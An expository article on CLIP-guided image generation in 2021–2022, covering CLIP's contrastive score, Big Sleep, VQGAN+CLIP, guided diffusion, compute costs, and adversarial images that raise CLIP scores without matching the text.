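# CLIP-guided image generation, 2021–2022: from VQGAN+CLIP to guided diffusion

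## What CLIP measures and why it could steer an image generator

CLIP-guided image generation is a family of methods for making pictures from text. These methods combine an image generator with CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021 and that together score how well an image matches a text. Most of the generators had not been trained on captions. Artists and programmers added CLIP as a separate model, used its score to push an image towards a text, and shared the code as free notebooks (web pages that run a program on a remote graphics processor). After about a year and a half, generators trained on text, with weights that anyone could download, replaced these methods for most uses.

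A session in 2021 went roughly like this. Someone with a Google account opened a notebook in Google Colab, typed "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh" and pressed run. The program started from random pixel values, so at first there was nothing to see. Over the next minutes shapes came out of the murk, and the finished picture had a background much like that of *The Starry Night*. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, print that picture among their examples. Their program made 400 small adjustments per image, which took 188 seconds on a fast data-centre card (the V100) and 935 seconds, almost 16 minutes, on the K80, the largest card that a free account could easily get. (They also claim less than three minutes in a Colab notebook, which none of their own timings quite supports.)

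Neither model in that program had been trained to generate images from text. The generator had learned to reproduce images without captions, and CLIP cannot produce images; it takes an image and a phrase and returns a similarity score.

### The score

One of CLIP's two networks, the image encoder, takes a small square image (224 by 224 pixels in the versions of January 2021) and turns it into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding. The text encoder does the same for a phrase of up to 76 word pieces, and its list has the same length. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g(c)$ that of caption $c$, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

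$$s(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

It is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that began with every word occurring at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP scores how well a text matches an image, rather than writing captions, largely because scoring was more efficient to learn. The researchers first trained a network to write each image's caption, but it took about three times as long to learn to recognize ordinary object classes as a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contained, in no order. Predicting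 which text belonged to which image, instead of predicting the words, made learning another four times as efficient.

The training objective puts that question to whole batches at once. From a batch of $N$ pairs the two encoders produce all $N^2$ scores $s_{ij}$, where $i$ counts images and $j$ counts texts. Only the $N$ scores with $i=j$ belong to true pairs. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

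The first term is small when image $i$ scores higher with its own text than with any other text in the batch, and the second is small when text $i$ scores higher with its own image than with any other image. This is called a contrastive objective. Radford and colleagues used $N=32{,}768$, which gives over a billion scores per batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in score counts. Training adjusted $\tau$ along with the weights, starting from 0.07, and capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, even a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption about 148 times as probable as another.

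The formula also limits what a CLIP score can mean. Adding the same constant to every score in the batch leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 percent match. Training only rewarded the right caption for scoring higher than the other 32,767. No term in the loss measures whether an image is sharp, well composed or physically possible. The training images all came from the internet and were altered only by resizing and random square crops. The score works well on images like these. When CLIP classified photographs by choosing the class name with the highest score, it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 had learned from. That result doesn't show how well the score works on images unlike the training data, which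 became a problem in the notebooks.

### From a score to a direction

Every operation in CLIP's image encoder is differentiable: a tiny change of the input produces a tiny, computable change of the output. Training depends on this. An algorithm named backpropagation works backwards through the network and computes how the loss would change with each weight. With the weights frozen, the same calculation can run all the way back to the input and give the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. A positive derivative for the red value of one pixel means that slightly more red there would raise the score. For a 224 by 224 colour image that makes 150,528 derivatives, and a single backward pass yields them all, where trial and error would need a separate evaluation for each. Together they form the gradient $\nabla_x s$, and the obvious thing to do is take a small step along it and repeat:

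$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x,c)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. CLIP in this loop is a learned judge, a trained model whose score rates or steers another model's output.

Nearly every combination of pixel values is meaningless, and an optimizer that changes pixels directly can produce any of them. This gives it many ways to reach an adversarial image, which a model such as CLIP scores highly even though people do not see in it what the score implies.

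Most users therefore put a generator in between. A generator $G$ turns an array of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $x=G(z)$. If $G$ is differentiable too, the chain rule carries the gradient on through it:

$$\nabla_z\, s(G(z),c)=\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x s(x,c)$$

The program now adjusts the latent code, and only images within the generator's reach can appear. (Diffusion models take the gradient in a somewhat different way, at each step of their sampling.)

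Changing an image to activate a neural network was an old idea by 2021. DeepDream, a program from 2015, altered a picture until it strongly activated chosen neurons of an image classifier, with psychedelic results. Researchers in feature visualization used much the same method to learn what a given part of a network responds to. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge the influence of this older work and call their method "surprisingly similar" to it. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a blog post written while the new scene was forming, the programmer Ryan Murdock named his CLIP program The Big Sleep partly in allusion to DeepDream. A closer precedent came in 2017, when Nguyen and colleagues steered an image generator with separately trained networks, including one that wrote captions, and so already had a form of text-to-image generation. CLIP extended the possible targets from a classifier's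 fixed list of labels to any phrase that fits in its text encoder, since it gives a score, and hence a gradient, for each one.

### The generators

The oldest of the generators is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It consists of two networks in competition. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Training looks for

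$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

so $D$ improves at telling the two apart while $G$ improves at defeating it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to the police and a gang of counterfeiters. They prove that with unlimited capacity the game has a single solution, at which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ can do no better than answer one half every time. Real networks carry no such guarantee, but they can get close enough to be useful. For use with CLIP only $G$ matters: it is a differentiable function, and a random latent code usually gives something that looks like an image.

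A VQGAN compresses images and reconstructs them. In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer built it from an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a coarse grid of vectors, typically 16 by 16. The model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, a learned set of usually 1,024 vectors, and the decoder turns the resulting grid back into pixels. A 256 by 256 image is stored as 256 codebook choices of 10 bits each, or 2,560 bits, compared with about 1.6 million bits for the raw pixels. At this level of compression, a decoder trained only to minimize pixel-by-pixel error would tend to produce blurry images. Esser and colleagues instead compared images by features that matter to perception, and added a GAN-style discriminator that evaluates patches of the image.

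A VQGAN trained this way learns mostly local detail, namely which textures and edges a codebook entry represents next to its neighbours. Esser and colleagues used a second model, a transformer that predicts the grid's entries one after another, to produce the overall composition. The CLIP notebooks kept the VQGAN but dropped the transformer, so CLIP's gradient determined the composition instead.

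Diffusion models, in the form that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical, learn to undo noise. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the 1,000 steps and the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, about 0.6 percent of the original image's amplitude remains at the end. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Its loss is the squared error, $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

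To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the single-step counterpart of $\bar\alpha_t$ and $z$ is fresh noise. Each step takes away a small fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds some new random noise with weight $\sigma_t$ (none at the last step). Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$, with the prediction in place of the true noise, gives a guess at the finished image from any point along the way:

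$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A diffusion model's denoised estimate of the image is vague early in sampling and sharper towards the end. Sampling takes hundreds of steps, and an outside signal can influence each one, whereas a GAN produces its image in a single pass.

### Ranking samples or following the gradient

OpenAI first used CLIP in image generation to select among finished images, which required no gradients. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes DALL-E, a transformer with 12 billion parameters trained on 250 million image-text pairs to continue a caption with a sequence of image codes. For each caption, the researchers drew 512 samples, scored them all with CLIP and kept the best. Later comparisons also selected DALL-E's samples this way. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues,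 2021), for example, compared random samples from several systems, but showed the best of 256 by CLIP score for DALL-E and unselected samples for its own model.

Five people voted on each comparison between DALL-E and DF-GAN, an earlier text-to-image system. DALL-E's image won the vote on realism 90.0 percent of the time and on match to the caption 93.3 percent of the time. Unless they noted otherwise, Ramesh and colleagues used the best of 512 images as ranked by CLIP, so these margins seem to reflect both DALL-E's generation and CLIP's ranking.

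Ranking and gradient guidance use the same CLIP score, but gradient guidance optimizes it much harder. Choosing one image out of 512 adds at most nine bits of information from CLIP. Even if the score is wrong, the chosen image is still one the generator produced without CLIP, so little is lost beyond the wasted samples. Gradient guidance lacks this safeguard because it adjusts every number in the latent code at each of several hundred steps and can end up at codes that random sampling would practically never produce. It could therefore get an astronaut by van Gogh out of a generator that had never learned from text, while 512 random samples from that generator would almost certainly include no such picture. It can also find images that score highly only because of errors in CLIP.

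People outside OpenAI had little choice between ranking a generator's samples with CLIP and steering the generator with CLIP's gradients. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but held back those of DALL-E's transformer, so nobody outside the company had a strong text-trained generator whose samples were worth ranking. Computing the gradients requires CLIP's weights, not just scores from a web service, and the weights were free to download. ML Berkeley describes the CLIP programs as something of a hacker's attempt to reproduce what DALL-E had promised.

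### From January 2021 to August 2022

- **5 January 2021.** OpenAI released CLIP's code and two of its smaller models. By ML Berkeley's account it took a day for people on Twitter, Murdock among them, to start steering image generators with it.
- **Later in January 2021.** Murdock published The Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to a GAN.
- **February 2021.** Ramesh and colleagues published the DALL-E paper, with CLIP as the ranker.
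- **April 2021.** Programs that joined CLIP to VQGAN appeared, from Katherine Crowson and Murdock working separately. Notebooks that used CLIP to guide diffusion models followed in the course of the year.
- **December 2021.** Nichol and colleagues published GLIDE, a diffusion model trained on captions, and compared CLIP's gradient with a way of steering that needs no outside judge. They released a smaller version of the model.
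- **January 2022.** OpenAI released the weights of ViT-L/14, the largest of the CLIP models built on the vision transformer design, a full year after the first ones.
- **2022.** Google presented Parti, another text-trained transformer. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of neural networks in AI art, puts it ahead of all other text-to-image models on FID, a measure of how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones.
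- **22 August 2022.** Stable Diffusion came out, a text-trained diffusion model with public weights. It still contained a piece of CLIP: the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the generator to work from. Generating an image no longer required CLIP's score or its gradient.

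## Optimizing a latent code: from Big Sleep to VQGAN+CLIP

The programs of early 2021 all generated an image, scored it with CLIP, used the gradient to improve the score, and repeated. They differed in which values they adjusted. Ryan Murdock's Deep Daze adjusted the weights of a small untrained network, and his Big Sleep adjusted the inputs of a GAN. VQGAN+CLIP adjusted the grid of vectors that a VQGAN decodes into an image. This choice determined which images the search could reach and how much of their plausibility had to come from CLIP, which was not trained to judge whether images are plausible.

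### Deep Daze and Big Sleep

Murdock was 23 and studying cognitive neuroscience at the University of Utah when Digital Trends interviewed him about Big Sleep. His Deep Daze uses a SIREN, a network that takes the coordinates of a single point and returns the colour there. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a sine: $h\mapsto\sin(\omega(Wh+b))$. To draw a picture $F_w$, the program runs the network once for every pixel position. The whole picture therefore sits in the weights $w$, and the gradient changes those:

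$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\nabla_w s(F_w,c)$$

This network starts from random weights for each prompt, and by the end of the search it can draw only one picture. Each weight affects many pixels, so stray specks are harder to produce than when an optimizer sets every pixel separately. But the network hasn't been trained on photographs, so any resemblance to a real scene has to come from CLIP. A packaged version uses 16 layers by default, according to its SourceForge description, with 32 as an option for people with enough computing resources.

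Big Sleep followed CLIP's release within two weeks. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository of a command-line version to 18 January 2021. Big Sleep generates images with BigGAN, a GAN from Google that covers the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. BigGAN takes a random latent vector and a class vector, which is normally 1 for the wanted category and 0 for every other. Big Sleep uses the gradient to change both vectors, so it can arrive at a mixture of categories, such as lampshade and jellyfish, that matches no photograph in the training set.

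*Generative Search Engines* (Colton, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which Murdock co-authored, examined the program at length. Colton and colleagues were surprised that a network trained to produce photorealistic hamburgers and dogs could also produce "The inside of a black hole". The search usually converged before 200 steps and sometimes after 50. People in the online scene had also tried evolutionary methods, which vary the latent code at random and keep the variants that score best. Colton and colleagues report from unpublished results that these methods were up to three times slower and gave clearly worse images. This evidence is informal, but it fits the advantage gradients have over trial and error.

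Because of its training, BigGAN usually produces a dog or a bird from a random latent vector and a random class vector, and many finished images still looked like one. Colton and colleagues therefore drew 20 random starting pairs and began from the one whose CLIP embedding was closest to the prompt and furthest from "dog" and "bird". They also found that after a change to the code, a notebook might still run but produce images that no longer matched the prompt or had no content at all.

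### The move to VQGAN, and who made it

Swapping the generator took little work. By ML Berkeley's account, Murdock was posting images made with the decoder for DALL-E's image codes less than eight hours after OpenAI released it. VQGAN has a similar latent code, a grid in which each vector mainly controls one patch of the picture, so a search can change the sky while barely changing the ground. This is hard in BigGAN, where any number in the latent vector can affect the whole image. VQGAN+CLIP also needs no class vector, so its images are not biased towards dogs and birds in particular. ML Berkeley describes the results as less like paintings than Big Sleep's and more like sculptures, with a material quality, as if made by hand.

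Both Murdock and Katherine Crowson have been credited with this combination. The author contributions in the VQGAN-CLIP paper credit Crowson with having "originated the idea of combining VQGAN with CLIP". Stochastic Labs' residency biography, *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, credits Murdock with having "originated the approach of combining VQGAN & CLIPs". In their acknowledgements, Crowson and colleagues state that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, and that he declined an invitation to become a co-author.

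They cite two of Murdock's Twitter posts as evidence. The posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, date them to 4 and 6 March 2021. In the later one, Murdock writes that he is working on using a particular CLIP model with VQGAN. So he was showing this work in public about a month before "early April", when, according to ML Berkeley, he and Crowson both started their experiments. The posts don't show when Crowson began.

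Big Sleep came first, and VQGAN+CLIP uses the same approach with a different generator. *A brief history of PyTTI*, from the documentation of a later program, PYTTI-Tools, describes Crowson's notebook as inspired by Murdock's work. But Crowson's was the version that people could use, from April 2021, and others built on it. By August, the *List of VQGAN+CLIP Implementations* (2021) included notebooks with different ways of preparing the image for CLIP, a command-line program for people with their own graphics card, and what seemed to be the first English translation of a Crowson notebook.

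### One iteration

The sizes below are the defaults of a widely used program derived from Crowson's notebooks. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent code $z$ is a grid of 32 by 32 vectors with 256 numbers each, or 262,144 in all. The codebook has 16,384 entries. The program starts by filling the grid with randomly chosen codebook entries, whereas Crowson and colleagues describe starting from random pixel values. Either way, the first image is meaningless. Each iteration goes as follows.

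1. **Quantize.** The program replaces each vector $z_{ij}$ in the grid with the nearest codebook entry, $z_q=\operatorname{argmin}_{e_k}\|z_{ij}-e_k\|$.
2. **Decode.** VQGAN's decoder turns the quantized grid into an image.
3. **Augment.** The program makes many altered copies of the image, with random crops, shifts, colour changes and noise, at CLIP's input size. A single unaltered image gives a very noisy gradient.
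4. **Embed.** CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding for each copy. The text embedding stays the same throughout, so the program computes it once, before the loop.
5. **Compute the loss.** The program measures the distance between each image embedding and the text embedding and takes the average.
6. **Backpropagate.** The gradient runs back through CLIP, the augmentations and the decoder to the grid.
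7. **Update.** An optimizer named Adam changes $z$.

Quantization should make the sixth step impossible. If $z_{ij}$ moves a little, its nearest codebook entry usually stays the same, and so does the image. The true derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a search that used it would never move. The program gets around this with a straight-through gradient. On the way forward it uses the quantized vector, and on the way back it acts as if quantization had changed nothing:

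$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}:=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_q}$$

Suppose the codebook holds only the numbers 0 and 1, and one latent value is 0.10. The decoder receives 0, the nearest entry. If the gradient at the decoder's input points toward a larger number, the program raises the latent value, say by 0.15 per step, to 0.25, 0.40 and then 0.55. The image stays the same for two steps and changes on the third, when 1 becomes the nearest entry. Small changes in one direction can therefore add up in the latent code until they select a different codebook entry.

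Adam, the optimizer, keeps two running averages for every number in the grid, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2,\qquad z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Crowson and colleagues set the learning rate $\eta$ to 0.15 and ran 400 iterations. On the first iteration $\hat m=g$ and $\hat v=g^2$, so practically every number moves by 0.15, whether its gradient is large or small. After that, a number whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by about 0.15 per iteration. If the random crops make the sign flip from one iteration to the next, the contributions to $m$ mostly cancel and the number hardly moves.

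After each update, the derived program also clamps each latent value to the range found in the codebook. Without this limit, a value could drift far outside the range and need many iterations to return.

### The squared spherical distance

Crowson and colleagues call their loss the squared spherical distance. If one scales the image embedding and the text embedding to length 1, both lie on the surface of a sphere (one with several hundred dimensions). The spherical distance between them is the length of the shortest path along the surface, which equals the angle $\theta=\arccos s$, where $s$ is the CLIP score. The code computes it from the straight-line distance $d$ between the two points:

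$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=2\left(\arcsin\frac{d}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

The second equality holds because a chord of a unit sphere has length $d=2\sin(\theta/2)$. So the code minimizes half the squared spherical distance, though the paper's name for the loss omits the factor of 1/2.

Colton and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 100 for convenience and found that good Big Sleep images tended to score between 20 and 50, so cosines of 0.2 and 0.3 are realistic values to try. At 0.2 the angle is 1.369 radians (78.5 degrees) and the loss is $1.369^2/2\approx0.94$. At 0.3 the angle is 1.266 radians (72.5 degrees) and the loss is about 0.80. The angles differ by only six degrees, but at the lowest temperature that CLIP's training allowed, a cosine 0.1 higher makes one caption about 22,000 times as probable as another.

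The missing factor of one half has almost no effect on a run with a single prompt. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, so doubling the loss leaves the steps the same. The factor matters only when the program adds another term to the loss, because it then changes the weight of the CLIP term relative to the other one.

One could also minimize $1-s$ directly. A small change in cosine changes the spherical loss by $\theta/\sin\theta$ times as much as it changes $1-s$. This factor is 1.40 at a cosine of 0.2, 1.33 at 0.3 and 1.21 at 0.5. When the program averages over many crops, the spherical loss therefore gives slightly more weight to crops that match the text badly, about 5 percent more to a crop at 0.2 than to one at 0.3. The two losses should behave much alike over the range that Colton's group reports.

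### Codebook sampling and the penalty on the latent code

An earlier version of the method, called codebook sampling, optimized probabilities instead of vectors. For each position in the grid, the program stored one number per codebook entry, converted these numbers into probabilities, and used gradient descent to make helpful entries more likely. This reflects the fact that a VQGAN image is a set of discrete choices, but with 1,024 positions and 16,384 entries, the program would have to adjust almost 16.8 million numbers, 64 times as many as in the grid of vectors.

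Crowson and colleagues dropped codebook sampling because it was too slow for interactive use and because they saw considerable room for better images. Optimizing the vectors directly was faster, but had a problem of its own: the pictures lacked structure. Augmentations helped, yet patches of unwanted texture often remained. So they added a penalty on large values in the latent code, known as L2 regularization:

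$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2$$

Here $N$ is the count of numbers in the grid and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty adds $2\alpha z_i/N$ to the gradient of each number, which pulls larger numbers more strongly towards zero. A number can stay large if CLIP's gradient pushes it consistently, but where that gradient is weak or keeps changing sign, the penalty shrinks the vector until its nearest codebook entry is one with small values. Crowson and colleagues describe this as encouraging parsimony, and found that the images became more coherent.

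They let the penalty fade during the run, "by 0.005 over the course of generation", without explaining whether that is a total or a rate. The derived program divides the penalty's weight by $2i+1$ at iteration $i$. By iteration 100 the weight has fallen to 1/201 of its nominal value, so the penalty acts mostly at the beginning, while the composition is still forming. (Its default weight is zero, though, so users who left the settings alone ran without any penalty.)

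The penalty doesn't combine with codebook sampling, which, according to Crowson and colleagues, tends to settle on particular codes early in a run, before the penalty has had time to work. Their evidence that the final version looks better is side-by-side images for four prompts. The regularized images show finer detail, but nobody rated them blind, and four prompts are too few to show how often the penalty helps.

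### Starting images, several prompts and masks

The same loop can edit a photograph if the program starts from the grid that VQGAN's encoder produces for it instead of a random grid. Nothing else has to change. Deep Daze could also start from a photograph, a technique its documentation credits to the artist Mario Klingemann. But a SIREN has no encoder, so the program first had to train the network to reproduce the photograph.

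A starting image only sets where the search begins. The loss has no term for staying near the photograph, so the result can drift further from it the longer the search runs. Klingemann also pioneered a stricter approach that uses the photograph as a second target and minimizes a weighted sum of the distances to the text and the photograph. Colton and colleagues built this into Big Sleep and tested 50 pairs of a target image and a prompt, generating 25 images per pair. They considered only about 2 percent of the results worth showing to other people, compared with around 5 percent when they used prompts describing imaginary scenes and no target image. They attributed the low rate to the double constraint, but BigGAN may also be bad at reproducing a given face.

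Crowson and colleagues compared their editing with Open-Edit, an earlier text-based image editor, on the kinds of edits its creators had used as examples. For the instruction "Red Bus", VQGAN+CLIP recoloured the bus, while Open-Edit shifted the colours of the whole picture. This comparison, too, consists of selected pictures without ratings.

Users often wanted several prompts at once. For these the program computes a loss for each text and adds them up:

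$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\theta_k^2}{2}$$

The two prompts "A watercolor painting" and "A baseball game", weighted equally, produce an image much like the one for "A watercolor painting of a baseball game". The derived program accepts a weight $w_k$ for each prompt, and a negative weight pushes the image away from that prompt.

A mask restricts the changes to part of the picture. The program sets the gradient to zero for every grid position outside the chosen region, so the vectors there keep their values. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because the decoder combines neighbouring positions when it computes a pixel.

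CLIP can also produce the mask. To turn a jacket into fur, the program cuts the photograph into many small crops, scores each against the word "jacket" and records the score at the crop's centre, giving a greyscale map of where the jacket probably is. Crowson and colleagues then apply a threshold two standard deviations below the mean. This would make sense for a map of distances, where low values mark good matches, but it can't be quite right for a map of similarities. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie that far below the mean, so the mask would cover at least four fifths of the photograph. During the edit, the program minimizes a weighted sum of each crop's distance to the target phrase and its distance to the original image, which preserves some of the original structure.

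### What an image cost

VQGAN+CLIP needed no training beyond what its two models had already had. Together they have 227 million parameters, and Crowson and colleagues deliberately kept the program under 11 GB of graphics memory so that it would fit on a K80. Users paid in time instead, because every image required its own optimization. The researchers timed ten runs per card and compared them with minDALL-E, an independent version of DALL-E with 1.3 billion parameters, and with the smaller GLIDE model that OpenAI had released:

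| Model | K80 | P100 | V100 | Training, in V100-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQGAN+CLIP | 935 s | 654 s | 188 s | 0 |
| minDALL-E | 216 s | 60 s | 16 s | 792 |
| GLIDE (released version) | 96 s | 19 s | 10 s | 19,200 |

On an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, VQGAN+CLIP took 230 seconds. According to the paper's text, it is about three times slower than minDALL-E and ten times slower than GLIDE. In the timings, however, it is 4 to 12 times slower than minDALL-E and 10 to 34 times slower than GLIDE, depending on the card.

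A K80 completes only about 77 of the 400 iterations in three minutes, so the claim of under three minutes in Colab may come from shorter runs or another card. On the hosting site Replicate, a program based on Crowson's notebook typically finished within three minutes on a T4, a newer card than the K80, with a default of 300 iterations. Users could have shortened the wait further by stopping early. Colton and colleagues fitted a line to Big Sleep's last 30 scores and ended the search once the line sloped downwards, though never before step 50. In one example, this cut a run from 113 to 78 seconds. Over 500 runs, only about 10 percent of the images from stopping early differed significantly from the best image of the full 300 steps, and many of those were no worse.

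Whether training a model would have been cheaper depends on how many images one wants. On a V100, minDALL-E saves 172 seconds per image, and its training took 792 hours, so it breaks even after

$$n=\frac{792\times3600}{188.3-16.3}\approx16{,}600$$

images. Crowson and colleagues give about 15,800, slightly lower than their own table implies, and about 384,000 for GLIDE. The comparison favours their method in one respect, because the zero in the table leaves out what OpenAI and the makers of VQGAN had spent on training the two models. For a single user that hardly matters, since both were free to download, and making 16,600 images with VQGAN+CLIP would keep a V100 busy for 36 days without a break. The commercial sites that offered the method were in a different position. They had run it more than 10 million times between them, and at that volume a trained generator would have used far less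 computing time.

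## How an image can score high with CLIP without matching the text

The programs of early 2021 used only the CLIP score to measure success. Drawing a cat raises the score for "a photo of a cat", but so do other changes to the image, some too small to see.

### The score rises and the picture stays the same

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, demonstrated this in two experiments. In one they attacked CLIP directly, without a generator. They took an ordinary photograph $x$ and a text $c$, and looked for a small change $\delta$ that would raise the score:

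$$\max_{\delta}\; s(x+\delta,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014 and which needs only one step. It computes the gradient once, keeps the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the same amount in that direction:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x,c)\big)$$

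The new image looked almost identical to the photograph and had a much higher CLIP score.

The other experiment used BigGAN, so the optimizer could change only the latent code. Liu and colleagues started from a code that gives a dog and maximized the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, with only a slight change in colour. When they averaged the score over randomly altered copies of the image, the same starting point soon led to a white cat, whose ordinary CLIP score had risen by about as much as the dog's. So BigGAN didn't prevent the optimizer from reaching a cat that met the original objective about equally well. The first search stopped at a dog, presumably because that was nearer to where it began.

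These two cases are hand-picked. For a broader test, Liu and colleagues had several systems generate an image for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They then used CLIP to pick the right caption for each image from 100 candidates, 99 of them random, and repeated the test with an older image-text network that Big Sleep does not use. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

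| Images | CLIP picks | Older network picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5 | 91.9 |

DM-GAN is an earlier text-to-image GAN whose training rewarded images that the older network rated as good matches for their captions. Images optimized for one network scored higher than real photographs on that network and lower than photographs on the other. An image made to fit a caption may really fit it better than a photograph captioned afterwards, so outscoring photographs doesn't prove an error. Big Sleep's 28.8 percent may also be partly due to the older network having been trained on photographs, which Big Sleep's images often don't resemble. But if Big Sleep's images really matched their captions better than photographs do, their score on the older network should have reflected at least some of that advantage.

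### A linear judge with 150,528 inputs

A much simpler judge than CLIP shows how a change nobody can see could matter so much. Suppose the score is just a weighted sum of the colour values in a 224 by 224 image, each between 0 and 1:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i,\qquad n=150{,}528$$

Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. No single value matters much, because moving one from 0 all the way to 1 shifts the score by only 0.001. Now move every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If each move has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

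$$\Delta s=\frac{1}{255}\sum_{i}|w_i|=\frac{150{,}528\times0.001}{255}\approx0.59$$

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. What remains typically grows only with the square root of $n$ (here with every weight exactly 0.001 in size):

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.001}{255}\approx0.0015$$

Both changes alter every value by the same amount, too small for a person to see, but one has 388 times the effect of the other. A photograph and a caption that fits it well typically have a CLIP score of about 0.3, so a shift of 0.59 would outweigh any real difference between a good match and a bad one.

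This also explains how a model like CLIP can work well on photographs and still fail when images are optimized to raise its score. Camera noise and image compression are not specifically related to the model's weights, so their effects on the score mostly cancel, whereas a gradient step is computed from those weights, so its effects add up.

The weight of 0.001 is only an assumption, and the linear estimate fails for large steps because CLIP's gradient changes with the image and a cosine can't exceed 1. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021), Stanislav Fort typically needed fewer than 100 steps to make CLIP assign a wrong class a probability above 90 percent. His images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes.

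Much also depends on the model's learned weights, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation either. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) compared the gradients of ordinary CLIP with those of a copy trained further on attacked images. Both models take 150,528 inputs, but the ordinary model's gradients looked meaningless, while the retrained model's showed structure related to the text. The linear sum also explains the FGSM photograph better than it explains the dog, because BigGAN's latent code contains hundreds of numbers, not 150,528, and the advantage of the best direction over a random one shrinks with the square root of that count.

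### One image that matches ten paintings

No picture can be a better *Mona Lisa* than the *Mona Lisa* and also a better *Guernica* than *Guernica*. According to CLIP, one can. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, optimized single images for the titles and artists of ten famous works at once. Their loss was

$$L(x)=-\min_{k}\,s(x,c_k)$$

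so each step improved whichever of the ten texts matched worst. They tried this in three ways:

| Image | CLIP score with the ten titles |
| --- | --- |
| The real artworks, each with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Pixels optimized from a random start | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| An existing image, each value changed by at most 15/255 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Latent code of an image decoder, searched without gradients | 0.32 to 0.38 |

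The image optimized from random pixels is unrecognizable to people. The information for every title is spread over the whole image, so it isn't a collage of ten small paintings. In a similar test with 25 ImageNet classes, one such image scored higher than 99.9 percent of the validation photographs that showed those classes. It also outscored 87 percent of the photographs in the 975 classes it wasn't optimized for.

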